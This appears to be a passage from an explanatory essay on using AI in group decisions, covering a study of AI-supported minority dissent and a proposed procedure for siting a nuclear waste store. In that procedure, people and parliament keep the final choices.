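Instead of drafting an agreement, AI can also support people who disagree. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which junior members of a group disagreed with senior ones. When an AI system posted counterarguments of its own, the juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised. When it posted paraphrases of their private messages, they felt less ownership of their views and could feel less safe. Senior members often discounted what the AI wrote. This fits earlier research in which people who really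 held a minority view prompted better solutions than people playing devil's advocate. AI may make it easier to object, but groups seem to take an objection more seriously when it comes from a person.

### A procedure for a waste store

These methods can be combined for a decision like the one about the three sites. The table shows one possible arrangement, which no government has tested as a whole.

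| Step | Who decides | What an AI system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone affected what the problem is and what would change their mind | The people affected | Translate and sort the answers, with the originals open to all |
| Split the problem into parts and say which are technical | Parliament, after hearing objections | Suggest a division and point out what it leaves out |
| Decide whose consent counts and until when they may withdraw it | Parliament | Explain what other countries did |
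| Estimate leakage, corrosion and cost | Experts, including some whom residents choose | Do most of the calculation |
| Compare the options | Anyone may add an option or a criterion | Search for new sites and find where the ranking changes |
| Discuss the choice | The participants | Draft statements of agreement and of disagreement |
| Choose a site | Parliament and the host community | Nothing beyond answering questions |

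A government can delegate most of the estimating and searching, because other people can check the results. It can delegate drafting and sorting if the participants can correct them. It shouldn't delegate the choice of problem, the rules for consent or the final decision. Parliament has to set the rules for consent before any community knows it is the leading candidate, because past attempts at consent-based siting show how easily people dispute such rules afterwards.

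Suppose that, after a public debate, parliament gives safety a weight of 0.45 and fairness a weight between 0.3 and 0.5, which ranks site B first. Then the community at B refuses. Without B, sites A and C tie at a fairness weight of 0.35, so parliament now has to decide whether the weight should be above or below that. An AI system could report this within seconds, but the new debate might take months.

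If A and C refuse as well, the government can improve its offer, look for other sites or leave the waste at the power stations. Before the search begins, Parliament should decide how long to wait and what will happen to the waste in the meantime. Otherwise the waste will stay where it is by default, beside communities that may never have agreed to keep it.
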